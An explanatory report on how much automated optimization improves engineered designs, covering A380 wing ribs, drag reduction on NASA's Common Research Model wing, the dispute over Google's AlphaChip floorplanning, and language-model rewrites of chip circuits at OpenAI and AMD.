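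The best-known optimized part that went into an airliner is the set of ribs in the leading edge of the Airbus A380's wing. FlightGlobal reports that Altair Engineering's software helped BAE Systems save 500 kg there. Thue (2010) describes the same saving, 1,100 pounds, as more than 40% of the baseline design's weight. Five engineers designed the 13 ribs in seven weeks. *Design of ribs in the leading edge of Airbus A380* (Kocvara, 2003) puts the saving lower, at about 15–20% compared with a traditional design.

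Both percentages could be correct if the "baseline" was an early, heavy draft. If the 500 kg saving was 40% of the baseline, the baseline ribs weighed 1,250 kg and the new ones 750 kg. If the new ribs were also 15–20% lighter than a well-developed traditional set, that set would have weighed 880–940 kg, and the saving against it would be only 130–190 kg. This explanation is a guess, and Kocvara may have been describing only some of the ribs. But the disagreement shows how much a reported saving can depend on the choice of baseline, even for parts that have flown.

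Ingenia's *Supersize Wings* describes how carbon-fiber parts, improved aluminum alloys and design optimization together made the A380's wing several tonnes lighter, so optimization accounts for only part of the reduction.

*Topology Optimization of an Aircraft Wing* (Walker, 2015) gives the clearest measurement of how a large saving on one part becomes a small saving on the whole. Walker studied the wing of the RV-4, a light aircraft that amateurs build from kits. Topology optimization made each rib 18.5% lighter but the whole wing only 3.7% lighter, because the ribs are about a fifth of its mass. Walker saved 10.8% of the wing's mass by also optimizing the spars and skin and building the fuel tank into the structure. Peak stress stayed about the same. The RV-4's wing uses plain aluminum sheet, which suits amateur builders, so it probably had more spare weight than an airliner's.

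| Part | Saving in the part | Saving in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| GE engine bracket | 84% | 0.03% of the engine |
| A380 leading-edge ribs | 15–20%, or over 40% | under 0.1% of the loaded aircraft |
| RV-4 wing ribs | 18.5% | 3.7% of the wing |

Thue nevertheless values the A380 saving at five additional passengers, or $4.5 million over the life of one aircraft.

### Drag on NASA's research wing

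The Common Research Model is an airliner design, about the size of a Boeing 777, that NASA developed for testing flow simulations. Its geometry is public, so research groups can compare their optimizers on the same wing. In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark* (2015), Lyu, Kenway and Martins minimized the wing's drag at a single cruise condition of Mach 0.85, or 85% of the speed of sound.

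The team enclosed the wing in a virtual box with 720 control points, each of which could move up or down to bend the nearby surface. In each round, the program reshaped the wing, simulated the flow and used the adjoint method to find how every control point affected drag, which took less computation than another flow simulation. An optimizer then chose the next shape. The wing had to produce the same lift, keep at least its original internal volume and stay within a limit on how strongly it pitched the nose down. To save computing time, the team ran 638 rounds on a coarse grid, 89 on a finer one and only 18 on the finest, which had 28.8 million cells.

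Drag fell 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts. (A count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient, the standard dimensionless measure of drag.) Most of the visible change came from eliminating a shock. At this speed, the air above the original wing goes supersonic and then slows abruptly, which wastes energy, whereas the new shape slows it gradually. The optimizer also distributed the lift along the span so that one component of drag came close to its theoretical minimum for a flat wing.

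Lyu and colleagues call an 8.5% drag reduction significant for a wing designed by experienced aerodynamicists, but they also give reasons to discount it. NASA's designers shaped the wing for the flow around a fuselage, which the benchmark removes. The wing performs worse alone, so some of the improvement comes from adapting it to the missing fuselage. The designers also gave the wing some deliberately aggressive features, partly to make it more interesting for research and partly to protect intellectual property. These left room for improvement that a manufacturer's own wing might not have. No airline flies this wing, so it is an established design only among researchers.

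Some of the drag reduction also depended on what the problem left out. The optimizer was allowed to thin the wing to a quarter of its original thickness at any point, and it did so near the tip, where a real wing that thin would need much heavier structure. When the team prohibited any thinning, drag rose by five counts, leaving a reduction of about 6%. The optimized wing also had a sharp leading edge, which works well at only one flight condition and tends to make the air separate from the surface at others.

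Airliners fly at a range of speeds and weights, so Lyu and colleagues also minimized the average drag over five conditions with slightly different speeds and amounts of lift. The resulting wing had a weak shock at all five. Its drag at the original cruise condition was about two counts higher than the single-condition wing's, so the reduction fell from 8.5% to roughly 7.5%, but it performed much better away from that condition. The team tested the two restrictions separately. If their penalties add up, the reduction with both would be about 5%. These figures are approximate because the team ran both variants on the coarse grid.

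The gain is smaller still for the whole aircraft. Lyu and colleagues added 100 counts of drag for the fuselage, tail and engine housings, then calculated Mach number times lift divided by drag, which is roughly proportional to how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel. The best value rose 4.1%, from 13.90 for the original wing to 14.47 for the five-condition wing. This compares each wing at its own best speed and lift. The original wing performed best at a lower speed and higher lift than those set for the benchmark, so some of the 8.5% gain came from moving the wing's best point to the benchmark's speed and lift.

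A better optimizer would probably have reduced drag very little further with the same 720 control points. Three more searches started from randomly distorted wings with ripples and sharp edges. All the searches ended with nearly the same shape, and their drag values were within 0.1 counts of each other. This doesn't prove that the shape is optimal, but it makes getting trapped in a poor local solution less of a concern for this problem. Adding control points wouldn't help much either, since a search with only 192 came within 0.6 counts of the full one. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in what the benchmark kept fixed, such as the wing's span and sweep.

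Changing these requires an optimizer to handle aerodynamics and structure together, because a longer wing has less drag but needs more material to support it. Kenway and Martins (2014), in *Multipoint High-Fidelity Aerostructural Optimization of a Transport Aircraft Configuration*, did this for the same NASA model with hundreds of variables for shape and structural thickness. They used a flow model without viscosity to keep the computation manageable. In a later paper with Lyu, they warned that such models lead to shapes that real airflow would separate from.

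A complete aircraft must also balance, which usually means that the tail pushes down and adds drag. *Efficient global aerodynamic shape optimization of a full aircraft* compares two ways of handling this on the NASA model with its body and tail. Optimizing the shape first and adjusting the tail afterward lost about four counts of the improvement. The other method includes the tail angle in the search from the start, which *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization of the Common Research Model Wing-Body-Tail Configuration* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2015) also recommends. Optimizers need a safety constraint too, because wings optimized only for low drag remain prone to buffet, a shaking caused by unsteady separated flow. *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, by Kenway and Martins, presents a way to make the optimizer avoid it.

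## Did reinforcement learning beat existing chip floorplanning?

In 2021, Google researchers made the best-known claim about automated chip layout. They reported that reinforcement learning could lay out parts of the company's AI chips at least as well as human engineers. Google has never released the designs of those parts, so the claim is much harder to check than drag optimization on NASA's research wing, whose geometry is public. Outside researchers have tested the method on other circuits, where it has mostly performed worse than older techniques. Google says it has used the method in every generation of its AI chips since the 2021 report.

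### How the method places blocks

A chip design reaches the layout stage as a netlist, which lists the components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, small logic gates that can number in the millions. The rest are *macros*, much larger blocks such as memory arrays, and one section of a chip may have a few hundred. A central part of floorplanning is macro placement, which means choosing where the macros go. Other software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires. Badly placed macros make the wires longer, which wastes power and delays signals.

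Engineers describe those delays with *slack*, the time a signal has to spare before its deadline. If the latest signal on a chip with a 1-nanosecond clock has a slack of −0.1 nanoseconds, the clock has to slow to 1.1 nanoseconds, and the chip loses about 9% of its speed. *Total negative slack* is the sum of the slack of all the late signals, so zero is ideal.

Exact wiring, power and slack are known only after a full run of cell placement and routing, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, therefore optimized a proxy objective. Their method, which Google later named AlphaChip, works like this:

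1. A program groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters and divides the chip's area into a grid.
2. A neural network reads the netlist as a graph and chooses a grid cell for the first macro, then for the next, until it has placed them all.
3. A second program finds positions for the clusters by treating the connections as springs and letting them pull, as Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains.
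4. The system calculates the proxy cost of the result. The reward is minus that cost.
5. Training updates the network, and the process repeats.

The cost has the form

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

with the weights that outside testers have used. The wirelength term estimates each connection as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its endpoints. Endpoints at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so they count as 7. The density term measures crowding in the fullest tenth of the grid, and the congestion term measures how heavily the layout would load the wiring channels at its tightest spots. No term measures timing.

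Simulated annealing can minimize the same cost by swapping and shifting macros already on the chip. AlphaChip's advantage over it is supposed to come from pre-training on earlier blocks. For the Nature results, AlphaChip was pre-trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours. Google Research reported that a network trained from scratch was still worse after 24 hours than a pre-trained one after 12.

### What Google reported

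Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed their method produced floorplans in under six hours that were "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures, including power, performance and area. They gave results for five blocks of Google's AI accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). They compared the method with human engineers, simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placement program from the University of California, San Diego.

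In an example its developers chose themselves, reinforcement learning improved the layout modestly and mainly saved time. In slides from 2021, Goldie and Mirhoseini compared two layouts of a block of the fourth-generation TPU. The human expert's layout used 57.07 meters of wire, and the automated one used 55.42 meters, or 2.9% less. Both violated nearly the same number of manufacturing rules. The human layout took six to eight weeks to produce, while the automated one took 24 hours.

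Google then began using the layouts in products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 AlphaChip blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, plus 7 in Google's Axion processor. They report that the margin over human experts grew with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek extended the method for its most advanced chips, in combination with standard industry practice. Neither account gives a figure for the improvement in a finished chip's power use or speed.

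Production use is evidence that the layouts were good enough to manufacture. A TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and Goldie and colleagues say that its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. But production use doesn't show that the layouts were better than those from existing methods, because annealing or a commercial tool might have done as well on the same blocks.

Google privately compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial placers once, in May 2020. Engineers ranked anonymized layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other 15 to 1, with 4 ties. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favor, since it used real blocks, final measurements and blind judging. Google has not published the layouts or the measurements, and Goldie and colleagues explain that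 vendors' licenses prohibit public comparisons.

### The dispute from 2022 to 2024

The first detailed challenge was "Stronger Baselines", a 2022 manuscript by a second group of Google researchers and outside colleagues. It argued that the Nature paper had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of annealing. The group gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting arrangement, and equalized the computing time. On 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM, annealing then usually found better layouts than reinforcement learning, and found them sooner.

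Google declined to let the group publish its manuscript. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support the manuscript's claims, and the AlphaChip team gave the committee short scripts that let reinforcement learning beat the stronger annealing. Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the manuscript's writers. He sued the company and alleged research fraud, which the AlphaChip team denies. Since the manuscript's TPU data are also private, outsiders can't tell which group ran the comparison properly.

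Google released code for the method in 2022, but left out the source code of some parts. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at UC San Diego rebuilt those parts and ran the system on public circuits. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they compared it with annealing, human experts and other placers, and it did not come out ahead. Kahng had written the commentary that Nature printed alongside the original paper. He retracted it in September 2023, and Nature attached a note to the paper saying that its editors were investigating the performance claims. (Kahng is not a neutral party either, because he helped create RePlAce, one of the programs AlphaChip claimed to beat.)

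A year later Nature removed the note and published an addendum in which the AlphaChip team described more of its method. Goldie and colleagues quote a Nature editor who wrote that little in the paper needed correcting. Google also released a trained network, which let outsiders test the method with pre-training for the first time. Google did not supply benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*. The article includes a comparison by Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has tracked placement programs for more than 20 years. Averaged over 18 circuits, annealing needed 17% more wire than RePlAce, and Google's method needed 35% more. But the Google figure came from San Diego's tests with the earlier code, and AlphaChip doesn't minimize wire alone.

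The most severe critique came in November 2024, when Markov (2024) argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the Nature paper had not improved on existing methods and that its results could not be reproduced. Some of his points are easy to check. The six-hour figure leaves out the 48 hours of pre-training, and five blocks are a small sample for measures as noisy as slack. His suggestion that Google used AlphaChip mainly out of loyalty to its own tools is speculation, and Goldie and colleagues call it absurd.

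Markov's article is also less independent than it looks. It cross-checks two critical studies. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov co-wrote one of them, "Stronger Baselines", and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he disclosed neither fact. The article now carries an expression of concern from its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which is investigating the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures.

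Later tests contradicted one of the critics' technical charges, that AlphaChip owed some of its performance to a commercial program. AlphaChip's preparation step used rough component positions from that program to adjust the clusters, which the Nature paper hadn't mentioned. The 2023 assessment found that wiring improved by up to 10% with these positions. Goldie and colleagues objected that the test had placed every component at a single point, which produced useless clusters. When they skipped the step on one TPU block, the wiring changed by less than 1%. When the San Diego team later repeated its own test with newer code and longer training, layouts made without the commercial positions had 3–7% less wire than those made with them.

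### The objections and the retest

*That Chip Has Sailed* raised four main objections to the 2023 assessment: the San Diego team had not pre-trained the network, had used far less computing power than Google, had stopped training too early, and had tested old manufacturing processes. The team then redid the work, and Cheng, Kahng and colleagues addressed each objection in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

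Pre-training helped on some circuits. The team compared training that started from Google's released network, which was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, with training from scratch. On the BlackParrot processor, the pre-trained network's layouts had 16–31% less wire, so the 2023 assessment probably underrated AlphaChip there. On Ariane, a smaller processor, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as a pre-trained one, which conflicts with Google's reports of a large speedup.

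Cheng and colleagues at San Diego kept 8 graphics processors but raised the number of programs collecting training experience from 26 to 256. The Nature work had used 16 processors and 512 collectors. The San Diego team allowed more training time to compensate, citing a later Google paper in which additional collectors speed up training without improving the final result. Stronger evidence that their copy was not badly undertrained is its result on Google's own public test circuit, a 7-nanometer version of Ariane. It reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 that Google had published.

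The team also doubled the length of training and repeated runs that failed. Some failed again, and two runs with identical settings on the same machine could end differently. On a circuit with 532 macros, training from scratch failed all three times, although the pre-trained network produced a layout.

The team added an open 7-nanometer design kit to the 45- and 12-nanometer ones to answer the complaint about old processes. It also converted Google's test circuit to a standard format and made versions two and four times as large. On these three circuits, estimated wiring was 12–14% shorter with annealing than with AlphaChip, and about 20–22% shorter with a commercial placer. Wiring in the human layouts was within 2% of AlphaChip's. These figures cover only wiring because Google's files lack the timing data for a full comparison.

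Cheng and colleagues list every objection and mark the remaining gap as "None", which is too generous. Google hasn't released the TPU blocks on which it claims success or the 20 blocks it used for pre-training. AlphaChip may well do better on circuits that resemble its pre-training blocks, but nobody outside Google can test this. The open 7-nanometer kit is an academic model, not a factory's process. The retest also followed the Nature paper in using a spring-based method to place the clusters, but Google now recommends a newer program called DREAMPlace for that step. Cheng's team tried AlphaChip with DREAMPlace on three circuits but, on its reviewers' advice, posted the results online instead of including them in the paper. The retest is therefore strong evidence about the 2021 method but weaker evidence about what Google uses today.

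As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no one outside Google who had successfully reproduced its results. In 2026, Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said that attempts to use reinforcement learning in core chip-design algorithms had not "really panned out", though his company competes with Google's free tool. Google has still not published results on the macro-heavy benchmarks its critics asked for. Goldie and colleagues point to results on Ariane and on a 2015 contest suite, but Markov replies that the circuits in that suite have only a handful of macros each. Placement researchers usually settle such disputes through contests in which independent experts check every result (Madden, 2026).

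### AlphaChip against annealing, experts and a commercial tool

The main part of the retest used three open circuits: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). The team laid out each circuit in all three processes, for a total of nine cases. Software from Cadence, a leading vendor of design tools, then placed the standard cells and routed every layout, so the team could compare finished wiring, power and slack as well as proxy costs.

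Annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wiring in seven. AlphaChip had the lower proxy cost only for MemPool Group, the largest circuit. Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip had better total slack than annealing in six cases, but their table shows five. Human experts beat AlphaChip across the final measures in five of the six cases with the two larger circuits, and they had better total slack in all nine cases.

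The results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometer process show how differently the methods behave:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wiring | Total negative slack | Computing or labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | −1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | −3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | −868 ns | 0.3 CPU-hours |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | −356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
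| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | −322 ns | under 12 hours |

Cheng and colleagues counted one graphics processor as ten CPUs when calculating CPU-hours, following the Nature paper. At the cloud prices they quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. The AlphaChip figure excludes Google's pre-training. Pre-training could be worthwhile if it were reused for many similar blocks, but fine-tuning alone took 24 times as much computing as annealing.

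Small differences in slack mean little here, because slack varies a lot between runs of the same method. When the team trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane in the 7-nanometer process, total slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. Over ten annealing runs, it ranged from −37 to −141. Wiring length varies much less, with a standard deviation of 1.5% for AlphaChip and 0.6% for annealing, and annealing's wiring was 11% shorter on average. The evidence that annealing produces shorter wiring is therefore much stronger than the evidence that either method produces better timing.

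Goldie and colleagues object to any comparison with commercial placers, because these are closed products and newer versions could have borrowed AlphaChip's ideas. To check for borrowing, the San Diego team ran three versions of the Cadence placer on Ariane, the earliest from 2019, before Google's first preprint. All three produced layouts with 13–17% less wire than AlphaChip's.

### A lower cost but not a better chip

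In the BlackParrot table, annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the reverse is true of the human expert. MemPool Group in the 7-nanometer process shows a similar mismatch. The commercial placer's proxy cost was 45% higher than AlphaChip's, but its layout used 15% less wire and 4% less power, and its total slack violation was about a third as large.

To measure the mismatch, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with proxy costs below 1.0 by proxy cost and by each final measure. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with proxy cost was 0.40 for wiring, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total slack. If two of these layouts are picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost has shorter wiring about 70% of the time and better total slack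 about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Goldie and colleagues had criticized a similar test in the 2023 assessment. They argued that its cutoff on proxy cost excluded most of the San Diego team's own results, and that machine learning often succeeds with objectives only loosely related to the final goal, as when language models learn by predicting the next word. The proxy may well track final quality better when terrible layouts are included, and it is probably useful for rejecting them. But an optimizer mostly chooses among good layouts, and for those the proxy barely predicts timing. The problem extends beyond AlphaChip. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) found that intermediate measures correlate weakly with final chip quality across 20 circuits and several placement methods.

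In 2026 the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the company Partcl held a macro-placement contest on the 17 IBM circuits, scored by the same kind of proxy cost. The winning team lowered its average cost from 1.4–1.5 in its first attempts to 0.9507, according to Naveen Venkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. Its program started from several arrangements and kept a change only if the exact score improved. It tested 11.7 million changes on graphics processors and kept about 2% of them. In one late version, estimated wirelength made up only 8% of the cost, so nearly all the remaining gains had to come from density and congestion. The reduction of about a third shows how much an extensive search can improve this score, but the team doesn't report wiring, power or timing for finished layouts.

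Reinforcement learning has also improved results on the same benchmark. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Chip Macro Placement*, a Stanford student project by Hagenlocker, Herrmann and Schreyögg, used a learned search to refine RePlAce's layouts. The refined layouts had a lower proxy cost than RePlAce's on 16 of 17 circuits and beat annealing on all 17. The students believe no published learned placer had previously beaten RePlAce on this suite's overall proxy cost. But their system starts from RePlAce's own solution, and RePlAce wasn't built to minimize this cost. In the San Diego retest, AlphaChip also had lower proxy costs than RePlAce on BlackParrot, but its wires were longer.

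### How much better than experts was the commercial placer?

A commercial automated placer did much better than AlphaChip, so AlphaChip's weak results don't show that experts leave little room for improvement. The retest reports wiring and worst slack for the commercial placer and the human experts in all nine cases. The clock speeds in this table are calculated from the worst slack and each circuit's target clock.

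| Circuit and process | Commercial wiring compared with human | Commercial clock speed compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | −13% | −4.5% |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | −11% | −3.3% |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | −4% | +0.7% |
| Ariane, 12 nm | −19% | −1.7% |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | −7% | −3.5% |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | −8% | −4.0% |
| Ariane, 7 nm | −29% | −2.0% |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | −6% | −2.3% |
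| MemPool Group, 7 nm | −5% | −0.2% |

The commercial placer used less wire than the human layouts in every case, by 4–29% with a median of 8%, and took between a few minutes and two hours. The human layouts had better total slack in seven of the nine cases and could run at a slightly faster clock in eight. MemPool Group in the 45-nanometer process was the only case where the commercial placer did better on wiring, power and both measures of slack.

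The human advantage in timing is less certain than the commercial advantage in wiring. If the two were equally good at timing, one side would win at least seven of nine independent comparisons about 18% of the time. The nine comparisons here aren't fully independent, because they cover only three circuits, and some of the differences in clock speed are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

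Shorter wiring is also an improvement in only one component of the chip. It saves power, but transistors and memories use power too. The commercial and human layouts were within 3% of each other on power in every case. On Ariane in the 7-nanometer process, 29% less wire reduced power by only 0.8%. Replacing these experts with the commercial placer would have changed the whole chip's power and clock speed by a few percent, and would usually have made the chip slower.

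The comparison probably favors the commercial placer somewhat. The San Diego team tested every method on a netlist it had prepared using that placer's macro positions. Software from the same vendor then finished all the layouts, which may also have helped the placer, though the team didn't measure the effect.

The human baseline was also fairly weak. The experts, who worked at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego, spent less than 12 hours on each layout, while Google's engineers spent six to eight weeks on one TPU block. A production team with that much time would have refined its layout much further, so the experts' layouts are closer to competent first versions than to mature designs. A finished commercial layout probably leaves less room to reduce wiring than the 4–29% found here. Google's 2.9% on the TPU block is closer to a comparison with a finished layout, but it covers a single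 block that the developers chose to show.

Engineers can also start from the commercial placer's layout and spend their 12 hours fixing its late signals, which might give them most of the wire savings without the slower clock. The retest did not include this combination. It also can't show how far any of these layouts is from the best possible one. Researchers study that gap with artificial circuits whose optimal placement they know in advance.

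## What do language models gain in production chip circuits?

AlphaChip and its rivals decide where a chip's blocks go, a task called floorplanning. Language models now rewrite the logic inside the blocks. The results can be checked more rigorously than a floorplan, because software can prove that the new circuit does the same thing as the old one. OpenAI and AMD have put some of these rewrites into commercial chips. Reported gains reach about 15% on individual circuits, and almost all the figures come from the companies that made the changes.

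### Rewriting a circuit without changing what it computes

Engineers describe a digital circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL) in a language such as SystemVerilog. The code specifies registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next, and the logic that computes new values in between. A synthesis program then builds the circuit from standard cells. Two descriptions that behave identically can still produce circuits that differ a lot in power, performance and area (PPA).

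Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, describe a typical optimization loop:

1. A language model edits the best version of the code so far.
2. A test program feeds 10,000 random inputs to the new circuit and the original, and a formal tool tries to prove that the two are equivalent.
3. A commercial synthesizer builds the circuit and finds its shortest clock period and its area. Another program calculates its power.
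4. The system keeps the edit only if it lowers the score, which is

score = (area / original area) × (power / original power) × (delay / original delay)

Random tests alone would miss rare errors. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. An equivalence checker either finds an input on which the two circuits disagree or proves that none exists.

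A rewrite of a multiplier in Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running AI models, cut its computation from two clock cycles to one and its cell area by about 15%. A two-cycle multiplier normally has registers in the middle to hold intermediate results, and a one-cycle version can drop them. But all the logic must then finish within one cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts 1 nanosecond and the two halves of the logic take 0.6 and 0.5 nanoseconds. Together they take 1.1, so the designer has to cut the delay by about 9% without adding more cell area than removing the registers saved. The result also arrives one cycle earlier, so the equivalence check must allow for the shift and the surrounding circuits must be ready for it.

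A two-cycle multiplier can usually start a new multiplication every cycle, before the previous one finishes, so halving its delay to one cycle doesn't double the number of multiplications per second. The shorter delay helps mainly when the next calculation needs the result.

Some rewrites gain nothing because the synthesizer would have made the same improvement by itself. In Google's best-known example, Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit from the matrix unit of a TPU, and it found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Google's designers confirmed that the change was correct and adopted it for an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools independently made the same improvement, so the finished chip was probably no smaller. Cuyckens and colleagues use a commercial synthesizer for this reason, since with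 a weaker one they would credit the language model with savings that a better tool makes anyway.

### Jalapeño and AMD's processors

OpenAI published its results on November 18, 2026, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), summarizes the figures:

| Circuit | Reported improvement |
|---|---|
| Jalapeño, one multiplier | about 15% less cell area, one cycle instead of two |
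| Jalapeño, one adder | about 15% less cell area, still two cycles |
| Jalapeño, whole vector unit | about 13% less cell area |
| Jalapeño, whole matrix unit | about 10% less cell area |
| AMD flagship graphics processor, key blocks | up to 14% better PPA |
| AMD next flagship CPU, key blocks | single-digit percentage better PPA |

The matrix unit does the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's arithmetic, and the vector unit operates on long lists of numbers. OpenAI began using its models on these circuits in early 2025 with GPT-4o. Its current models are far stronger, so they might find more improvements.

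The Jalapeño percentages are weak evidence of how much mature designs can still improve, because the baseline was OpenAI's own earlier version of a new chip. OpenAI's engineers might have found some of the same savings themselves before manufacture. According to 凤凰网, tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but the area saving is an estimate because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits for comparison.

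AMD's blocks are much closer to mature designs. AMD sells its processors in a competitive market, and OpenAI describes the graphics blocks as already highly optimized. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and added others to the design files for future versions. This is good evidence that AMD's engineers found the changes useful, because an error in a manufactured chip is very expensive.

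The size of the improvement is much less clear. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it calculates the 14%, how many blocks came close to that figure or what a typical block gained. If 14% is the fall in one measure, such as area, with power and delay unchanged, the saving is substantial. If it is the fall in the product of all three, as in the score above, equal improvements would be only about 5% each (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). Neither company has published measurements on finished AMD chips.

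OpenAI also describes the AMD work as roughly a year of design progress in under five months. This measures the improvement in years of progress at AMD's usual pace. Taken literally, it implies that the models worked at least 2.4 times as fast as AMD's engineers normally do, and that the engineers would have achieved a similar improvement themselves about seven months later. On that reading, even highly optimized blocks still had room for a year's worth of improvement, and the models achieved it sooner without going beyond what people could do. But the comparison depends on how many engineers AMD would have assigned, which isn't public either.

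The smaller gain on the CPU may mean that AMD's CPU blocks had less room for improvement, or just that the project was at an earlier stage.

### Nvidia's learned adders

Nvidia used automatically designed circuits in its products several years earlier, without a language model. Adding two binary numbers quickly is hard because a carry can travel from the lowest digit to the highest. Fast adders therefore compute the carries in a branching network of small cells. More cells can make the network faster but also larger. Engineers have published standard arrangements of these cells since the 1960s.

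*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to search for better arrangements of the cells in an adder. A neural network added or removed one cell at a time, and its reward was the improvement in area and delay after synthesis. At the same delay, the resulting 32-bit adders used up to 16% less area than existing designs, and the 64-bit adders used up to 30% less. In a 2022 post on Nvidia's technical blog, the researchers reported that their 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool at the same delay, and that Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors contain nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI.

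This gain is larger than the one OpenAI reports, and it is on one of the most studied circuits in computing. It is also a best case, for one width and one delay target. Adders suit automated search unusually well because the search space is simple and a program can score each candidate exactly, whereas a whole vector unit contains many different circuits that have to work together.

### Larger gains on open designs

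Academic results on published circuits often look much better than 14%. Cuyckens and colleagues used their system to improve an open, hand-optimized multiply-accumulate unit (a circuit that multiplies numbers and adds up the products), and it cut the area-power-delay product by 36%. That equals a cut of about 14% in each measure if all three improved equally. The system also had more freedom than a strict rewrite allows, because for this circuit they replaced the proof of equivalence with an accuracy check that let outputs differ from a precise reference by up to 0.1%.

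The same experiment shows how much a weak baseline can inflate a gain. Cuyckens and colleagues also had a language model write the unit from scratch and then optimized that draft. Optimization reduced the product by 72%, from 174.8 to an average of 49.3. The hand-optimized unit scored 36.9 before the system changed it, so the optimized draft was still, on average, a third worse than the human design.

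Power savings can also be large when the original designer paid little attention to power. *Clock gating* saves energy by stopping the clock from reaching registers whose values aren't about to change. *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) reports an average power reduction of 23.6% on five designs, more than a commercial tool achieved. Four language-model agents each applied a different gating technique, and the system accepted an edit only if it preserved the circuit's function, reduced power and stayed within limits on area and timing. The savings depend on the workload, because a register that is idle in one program may be busy in another.

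OpenAI tested its models on two small open processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, which use the free RISC-V instruction set. The first task was to increase the throughput of the existing code, and the second was to write a new processor from a written specification. Across 9,881 scored runs, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average on the first task for both processors. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at a similar budget, so ability on this kind of work is rising quickly. But these scores are weak evidence of how much mature designs can still improve, because PicoRV32 was designed to be small rather than fast and had a lot of speed left to gain.

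All five models scored higher when they wrote a processor from scratch than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the new designs could leave out features such as performance counters and some extra instructions. It says future tests need stricter requirements, an area limit, and timing checks after physical synthesis.

The Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine (BOOM), a larger open processor that university teams have developed for more than a decade, gives a better idea of how much those checks matter. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents improve it for less than a month, without human intervention in the design. The new version completes 85% more instructions per clock cycle and has a 27% faster clock, so it runs a standard set of test programs 2.34 times as fast, but it takes up 33% more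 area.

Those clock and area figures apply to an old 130-nanometer manufacturing process, which the agents could use to measure their designs because it is open. Cui and colleagues also synthesized the result in a commercial 16-nanometer process that the agents never saw. There the slowest path was about 14% longer than the original's, and the area was 21% larger. The speedup in that process would be roughly 1.85 / 1.14, or 1.6 times. That gain of about 60% is still large, but it is less than half of the 134% improvement in the 130-nanometer process.

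At an earlier stage of the project, Cui and colleagues told the agents to maximize instructions per cycle, which proved to be a misleading proxy for speed. One design improved instructions per cycle by 74%, but its slowest path became 2.5 times as long, which would have made the processor about 30% slower overall. Cui and colleagues then switched the objective to actual running time.

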